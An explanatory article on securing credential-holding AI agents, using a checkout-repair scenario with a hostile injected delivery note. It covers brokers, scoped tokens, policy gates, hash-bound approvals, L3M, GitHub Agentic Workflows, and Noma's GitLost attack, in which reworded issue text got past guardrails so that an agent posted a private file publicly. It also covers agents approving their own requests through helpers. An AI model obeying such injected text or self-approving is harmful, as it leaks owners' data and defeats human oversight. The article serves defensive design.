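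The vault may not be able to narrow a token's permissions either. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* gives the example of a Slack token that can both read channels and post messages. Anthropic's vault cannot make the token read-only, so the administrator has to request a narrower one from Slack. The administrator can block the agent's posting tool, but the original token still permits posting.

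*The Agent Access Model*, an architecture by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes issuing a new credential for each task, such as one that lets an agent read three named tables for ten minutes. Someone writes a template for each kind of task in advance, and the agent gets only the rights that are both in the template and held by the person who started it. Each credential is a token tied to a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

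Under DPoP, the standard for tying tokens to keys in this way, the harness signs each request's type and address but not its body. If the checkout's new connection limit is in the body, the signature would be equally valid for a limit of 80 or 8,000. Silverlock therefore calls for the harness to finalize the complete request before a policy checks it, and then send exactly that request.

Even precise permissions can be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token for reading documents and sending email also allows emailing a confidential document to a stranger. Silverlock's solution is to remove rights as the task proceeds. After the agent reads protected data, the system could block all outside destinations, and the agent could not regain access to them until a new task began. This enforces the order that Meta's rule requires within a session, though a broad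 policy would also block legitimate messages.

When one agent passes work to another, the permissions it passes on should shrink. *Bounded Agents* notes that existing standards can record who delegated to whom but do not necessarily reduce what each agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a small broker, about 160 lines of code, that issues a new token at each step with no more rights than the previous one. The broker signs every token, so an agent cannot remove a restriction without making the token invalid. It blocked four attacks that succeeded without it, including token theft and a compromised helper agent. The test does not show how well the broker would withstand attacks designed against it.

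### Separate identities for reading and writing

Kenney and colleagues advise using one identity for reading and another for writing. On GitHub, for example, one token could allow only copying a repository, and another could also allow uploading changes. The divided checkout agent already separates reading from writing, so its observing part would use a connection called `shop-logs-read` and its executor would use one called `checkout-limit-write`. An instruction in the delivery note could make the reasoning part request more logs, but the connections available for that request could not change a setting.

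Each service's records also show a different name for each of the two tokens, so an engineer can see which part of the agent made a change. If the shop suspects an attack, it can cancel the write token and let the agent keep investigating.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the agent no standing write credential. Only the broker has one, and it uses that credential after verifying that a proposed change has been authorised. According to the paper, if the agent had a write credential, a compromised program around it could skip the approval step and call the service directly.

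The separation works only if the broker can identify which part sent a request. If the broker accepts a request for `checkout-limit-write` from the reasoning part, it becomes a confused deputy. In Managed Agents, the credentials in a session's vaults apply to every agent in that session, so the shop could run the observing and acting parts in separate sessions, each with its own vault.

The same problem can arise between people. hi120ki describes two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who have each stored a token for the note-taking service Notion in their own vault. Anyone with API access to the shared workspace can use any vault in it, so Bob can start a session with Alice's vault and read her notes. Anthropic's console displays a warning about this. hi120ki recommends reserving the console for administrators and giving everyone else an interface that limits each person to their own credentials.

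### The broker as a target

A broker puts many credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues cite this as evidence that hosted platforms concentrate credentials, but note that the disclosure does not show that the intruder took or used every secret.

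In a guide to Managed Agents, Pluto Security warns that a single API key gives access to every agent and session in a workspace. Someone who steals that key could start a session with the shop's vault and change the configuration without breaking into the vault or learning the password. The shop should therefore protect the key as carefully as the credentials in the vault, and keep it away from the agent.

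Encryption helps protect credentials if someone copies the vault's storage. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says the service encrypts credentials before storing them and releases them only for a signed request. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping keys in hardware that can use them but not export them. An intruder could then use the keys only while they had access to the hardware, whereas a copied password works until somebody replaces it.

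Credentials are easier to replace when they are stored in one place. An administrator can change a credential in Anthropic's vault, and running sessions will switch to the new one without a restart. When credentials are scattered across configuration files, an update can easily miss one service, as happened with the checkout and refunds services.

The shop also has to plan for the broker failing. Silverlock argues that if the shared control system fails, it should block requests instead of letting them through unchecked. Blocking is safer, but a broker failure during the checkout outage would leave the agent unable to read the logs or make the repair. The engineers would need an emergency account that does not depend on the broker, with credentials the agent cannot reach.

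## Checking and executing write actions

A credential broker lets the checkout agent use the configuration service without holding the service's key, but the broker doesn't check whether a change should be made. The reasoning part may have taken its proposal from a customer's delivery note, so the policy gate has to check the proposal before the executor carries it out.

### Requests with fixed fields

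A shell command is a poor way to propose the repair. Many differently worded commands have the same effect, and the effect of any one command can depend on the folder and settings in which it runs. A gate that reads commands has to work all of this out. A typed request is easier to check because it names an operation from a fixed list and fills in fields whose types the developer chose in advance:

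```
operation:      set_connection_limit
service:        checkout
current_value:  50
new_value:      80
```

The gate can check these fields with simple comparisons. For example, the shop's rules might require that the service is the checkout and the new limit is between 20 and 100. The `current_value` field protects against an outdated diagnosis. If an engineer has raised the limit to 70 since the diagnosis, the actual value no longer matches the one in the request, and the executor does not make the change.

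Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a gate that can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person to approve it on the spot. If no one responds, the gate denies the action. The gate accepts both typed requests and raw shell commands. Its 17 rules are in a file that the agent can't change, because otherwise the agent could approve its own requests.

A gate enforces only its written rules. The shop's rules, for example, would accept a limit of 100 when 80 is enough. The list of operations therefore matters as much as the rules for each field. If the list has no operation for switching off the payment check, no wording in the delivery note can produce a valid request to do it.

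### Approving exact content, once

Content can change between approval and execution. Suppose the agent writes a repair script, an engineer reads and approves it, and the executor later loads it by file name. If the agent rewrites the file after the approval, the executor runs a script that nobody has read.

Jing's first version had this flaw, because the gate verified the description of a request but not the file the request would run. Jing tested it by changing an approved file in seven ways, with a harmless decoy file as the target. In two of the tests, the system deleted the decoy.

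The fix ties the approval to the file's exact bytes. The gate computes a hash of the file when it makes its decision, and both the gate and the executor compute the hash again before the file runs. Any edit changes the hash, so the executor refuses to run the file. After the fix, none of the seven altered files ran. In a set of 31 attacks on approvals, adding the executor's check raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

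An approval should also work only once, because an engineer who approves one restart has not approved another during the busiest hour of the day. An earlier version of Jing's system let an agent reuse some approvals and blocked only 77.8% of the attempts. Single-use approvals raised this to 100%. The executor records that it has used an approval, because a separate clean-up step might fail and leave the approval valid. This defect had looked like an ordinary pass in the test results, and Jing found it only by replaying a used approval.

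Redaction complicates the byte comparison. If a request contains `[DB_PASSWORD_2]`, the engineer approves the placeholder but the executor sends the real password. The approval should therefore cover the text with its placeholder, which secret will replace the placeholder, and where that secret may go. If the system also stores a hash of the final request, the hash should be keyed to prevent password guessing.

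### L3M's separation of writing and running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that extends this idea to any code an agent writes. No party may both write bytes and run them. The paper adapts this rule from a memory protection that lets a program write to a region of memory or run its contents, but not both.

An L3M agent can edit a Makefile (a file of commands for building software), but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Editing any of these invalidates the approval. The model also can't add its own arguments when the file runs.

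Two agents can also split the work of compiling and running code. The builder compiles the code but isn't permitted to run the resulting program. The runner receives that program, identified by its hash, and can run it but not alter it. An injected instruction can still make the builder produce a harmful program, but the program won't run unless someone passes it to the runner. Compiling can itself execute code, so the builder also needs a sandbox, and L3M removes the builder's network access while it has the private source code.

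Checking an approved script's hash confirms that its contents haven't changed, but the script can still behave differently. If it reads the connection limit from a file that the hash doesn't cover, changing that file changes the result. A typed request has less of this problem because it contains the value itself.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of many individual checks. They do not claim a proof for a whole session, and a proof cannot show that the human was right to approve the file.

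### What Jing's study measured

Jing tested eight variants of an agent system on 313 cases. The cases were 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. The main measure of attack success uses only 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could not run on the test machine. The table shows five of the variants.

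| Configuration | Attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, executor and audit | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a hash check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The hash check makes no difference in this table because it addresses changes after approval, which these 117 cases don't involve. The sandbox blocked 27 of the 36 attacks that the gate had let through, probably because the operating system checks which file a command touches, however the command is worded. A developer who installed only the gate should therefore expect an attack success rate closer to 30.8% than to 7.7%.

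The sandbox also caused all the refusals. The gate allowed work in the agent's workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the folder where the session was running. Six of the 54 legitimate tasks needed to write somewhere the gate allowed but the sandbox did not. A shop could have the same problem if its gate allowed a change to the connection limit but the executor's credential did not.

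The 7.7% figure is an estimate from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. The model first gave a refusal rate of 20.4%, which Jing corrected to 11.1% after finding that the model had treated five harmless reads as writes. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that could be used to judge the sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect.

The two rates are close, but the model expected five attacks to succeed and five different ones did. Three of the successful attacks deleted files inside the workspace, and leftover files made the result of a fourth unreliable. The fifth deleted a decoy outside the workspace, which showed that the sandbox confined deletions less strictly than other writes.

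Comparing attacks with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence of its value. Among 88 attacks that Jing ran both ways, 45 got through only when the sandbox was off, and none got through only when it was on. In an early run without the sandbox, two test attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

The way Jing counts successes also affects the results. If the gate returns "ask", Jing counts the action as executed, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent approves its own request. A careful human reviewer would stop some of these actions. The same rule probably explains part of the 23.0% false-allow rate for the version with the sandbox (17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations).

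Jing also tested rules given only in a prompt. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had each model judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

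These figures need the same caution, because they count a model as having permitted the action even if it asked for confirmation, as its instructions required. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all the cases. The test used a different sample from the main benchmark, so 94.7% and 7.7% are only roughly comparable. The gap still suggests that a rule in a prompt is a poor substitute for a gate, especially if nobody answers the model's requests for confirmation.

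The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested his own system on a single Windows computer. Its most widely applicable result may be that testing revealed four defects design review had missed. One, an undefined variable, made part of the gate fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a refusal, so the broken code looked like strict security.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

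GitHub Agentic Workflows, released as a preview in February 2026, combines most of these controls. It runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tasks automatically when something happens in a repository. The user writes instructions for an agent in plain language, and a compiler turns them into a series of jobs with separate permissions.

All programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions task share one trust domain, so each can read the others' credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this suits predictable software but gives a compromised agent too much access. The designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and adopted the principles "don't trust agents with secrets" and "stage and vet all writes".

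The agent runs in a container behind a firewall. Two other containers hold its credentials, one for calling the model and one for using outside tools. The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly, so it requests each write by calling a "safe outputs" tool. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires this tool to check the form of each request and add it to a file. A later job, with its own write permission, reads the file and makes the changes.

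### The checkout repair on GitHub

Suppose the shop keeps the checkout's configuration in a private GitHub repository. A monitoring program opens an issue that contains the failing log lines, including the password and the hostile delivery note. The shop has allowed its workflow to create one pull request and nothing else. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the repair would then go through these stages:

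1. The first jobs check the role of whoever started the workflow and clean the text of the issue. They neutralise user mentions and HTML tags, and remove links to unapproved sites.
2. The agent reads the issue and the configuration, edits its own copy of the settings file and asks for a pull request. The tool reports success, although no pull request exists yet.
3. A program searches the job's output files for known secrets and masks them before uploading the files.
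4. A threat-detection job examines the proposed change.
5. A job with write permission validates the request and creates the pull request.
6. An engineer reviews and merges it, and the shop's normal deployment process applies the new limit and restarts the service.

Cleaning the text in the first stage doesn't remove the hostile instruction, because the instruction is in ordinary words. GitHub also has a filter for content from untrusted authors. In public repositories, it shows the agent only what owners, members and collaborators have written, unless the workflow's author changes the setting. The filter wouldn't help here even if the shop turned it on, because the shop's own monitoring program created the issue, which includes text written by a customer.

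The password also reaches the model. GitHub's design keeps the system's own credentials out of the agent's container, but the third stage masks secrets only after the agent has finished. By default, this masking covers only exact values of secrets that the workflow itself uses. The checkout's database password isn't one of them, so the shop would have to add its own masking step. It would also need a filter on the monitoring program to keep the password out of the issue.

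The mask leaves the first three characters visible to help with debugging. That reveals little of a long random key, but for `gull7pier`, the letters "gul" leave very few likely first words.

Threat detection has a better chance of finding a password in the pull request. As described in GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a model checks the agent's output and code changes for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it reports any of these, or if the check fails, the system writes nothing. By default, the same model that did the work runs the check, with a different prompt. An attacker may have influenced the text it reads and might get it to approve the change, but it has no write permission for the attacker to misuse. Workflow authors can choose another model, add ordinary security scanners or switch detection off.

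The writing job then validates the requests in a fixed order. It checks their form and number, cleans the text, filters links, and confirms that the agent may write to the chosen repository. It contacts GitHub's API only if every check succeeds. If the agent asks for more pull requests than the shop allows, the job rejects the whole batch.

None of these checks determines whether the change is right. A pull request has a typed outer form but can contain any edit to the configuration, so one that raises the connection limit and also switches off the payment check could pass all the fixed rules. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate, even within its limits. Authors can define their own kinds of safe output, and one that accepted only a new connection limit would prevent the agent from changing the payment check. With an ordinary pull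 request, the shop depends on threat detection and on the engineer reading the whole change.

### The GitLost attack

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that did not need to break the separation between reading and writing. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

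Levi opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive. The issue led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post the contents as a public comment. The attacker needed only the ability to open an issue, not an account in the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against such a leak, but after repeated attempts Levi found wording that got around them.

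The agent never received write permission. It read a file it was allowed to read and requested a kind of comment the workflow allowed. The leak was possible because the workflow combined untrusted text, private data and a public reply, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The separate writing job could limit the number of comments, but this configuration did not stop private text from appearing in them.

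Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with a well-worded prompt. That seems fairer than blaming the whole design, since a token limited to the one public repository would have prevented this leak. Noma, which sells security products for agents, calls the flaw critical. Its recommendations, reported in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, include minimal permissions and limits on what agents may post publicly.

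Reports conflict on whether GitHub documented the flaw. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. According to Forkast, GitHub issued no security advisory but did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration.

The October version of GitHub's specification covers leaks from private to public repositories. By default, the system restricts where a workflow can send private data, and a strict mode prevents workflow authors from turning the restriction off. It is unclear whether GitHub added these controls because of GitLost. The specification is a working draft that sets requirements, so it is not evidence of how often the controls succeed.

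### What the approver has to see

A person can catch a harmful change that satisfies every written rule, but only if the request shows what will happen. "Allow the agent to run `repair.sh`?" tells the engineer almost nothing. A better request for the checkout would be:

```
Change:     checkout connection limit, 50 to 80
Also:       restarts the checkout service
Evidence:   database reports 50 of 50 connections in use
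To undo:    set the limit back to 50
Permanent:  the restart may interrupt payments
```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the typed request and its own measurements. If the model writes them, an attacker who steers the model can write them too. Eisenach and colleagues likewise want the human to see an action's effect instead of a command to decode. But L3M's approval screen also includes the agent's own reason, and they warn that such a reason can omit where a value came from or what private data a request contains.

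An approver's attention also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If an engineer receives 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the engineer will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days. It's hard to stay attentive under those conditions, and the earlier finding that people accept most permission prompts suggests that many don't.

The shop can reduce the number of requests without giving the agent unrestricted access. The gate can approve small changes within a fixed range. The system can also combine related steps, so that the engineer makes one decision about the limit and the restart. GitHub's design similarly collects the agent's writes until the end of the run, so the engineer reviews one finished pull request instead of every command that led to it.

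The shop must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Jing's gate denies the request after a fixed time, and L3M does the same by default when it runs unattended. Denial is safer for most actions, but in this outage customers can't pay until someone raises the connection limit. An outage at night therefore requires either an engineer on call or a narrow repair that the gate can approve by itself.

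### When agents approve one another

A company might have a second agent approve requests instead of the engineer. Jing cites a warning that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can get around this by routing requests through each other. If the checkout agent can start a helper and the gate accepts the helper's approval, the checkout agent has in effect approved its own request.

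The gate therefore has to check each approver's identity and the source of its authority. It should reject approvals from the proposing agent, any helper the proposer started, and any agent the proposer can instruct. Similarly, in L3M an agent can grant permissions to its helpers but never to itself, and it can't start a helper with more permissions than it has.

L3M also uses a second model to review actions that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. The reviewer reads the proposed call and the agent's reason, then accepts the call or objects, and it can suggest a safer alternative. The agent may follow the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it. If the two still disagree, a human decides. The reviewer has no tools, and L3M treats a missing or unclear answer from the reviewer as an objection.

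This saves human attention, but it also lets an agent take an irreversible action with approval only from a reviewer model, which may even be the same model as the agent. Eisenach and colleagues therefore describe review as an extra defence and rely on limited permissions as the real boundary.

A reviewing model would be more useful to the shop if its evidence differed from the agent's. It could receive the typed request, the current configuration and the database's own connection count, but not the log. The delivery note could then still influence the proposal, but the reviewer would not read the note itself.

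### Review beforehand or reversal afterwards

Some mistakes are cheap to reverse, and for those, asking a person first may cost more than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *q* the share of harmful requests that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from a harmful action after any repair. If a review costs *c*, it is worth doing when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.5, a review is worth up to $10 when the potential loss is $20,000, but only 10 cents when it is $200. Making an action reversible lowers *L*, and reviewer fatigue lowers *q*. An attacker can raise *p* by sending many hostile requests, so an estimate of *p* from quiet months is unreliable during an attack.

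L3M uses reversibility to decide what needs review. Before an agent changes a file, the harness saves the old contents so that a human can later restore files to an earlier state. An undo fails if the file has changed again since, which prevents it from overwriting someone else's work. The harness determines each tool's reversibility from the operations it uses, and the harness won't start if a tool is declared more reversible than those operations allow.

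L3M also allows some irreversible actions without review. For example, an agent can upload code to a repository if a human has already named that repository as a destination. This rule limits where the agent can send data, but not what data it can send. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent able to read a key could copy it into a file and upload it, and L3M could not get it back. Reversal therefore can't replace redaction or a narrow list of destinations for protecting secrets.

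At the shop, a setting is often easier to reverse than its consequences:

| Action | What the shop can restore | What it cannot restore | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the connection limit from 50 to 80 | The old limit | Time lost if the database slows down | Automatic approval within a range |
| Restart the checkout | A running service | Payments interrupted by the restart | Approval, or a limit on frequency |
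| Switch off the payment check | The setting | Fraudulent orders already sent out | No such operation for the agent |
| Post a diagnosis publicly | The page without the comment | Copies that others have made | Secret filter and human review |
| Delete a storage volume | The data, if deletion is delayed | The data, once the delay is over | Delay and human approval |

A delay like Railway's 48 hours helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. The executor should therefore notify a person who was not involved in the request, and it should record the old value, the new value and the approval.

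The record can lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing's first log lost 9.66% of its entries with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Allowing only one program to write at a time eliminated the loss in further tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay hardly matters for a shop that changes a connection limit a few times a day, but a missing entry could leave an engineer without the value needed to undo a change.
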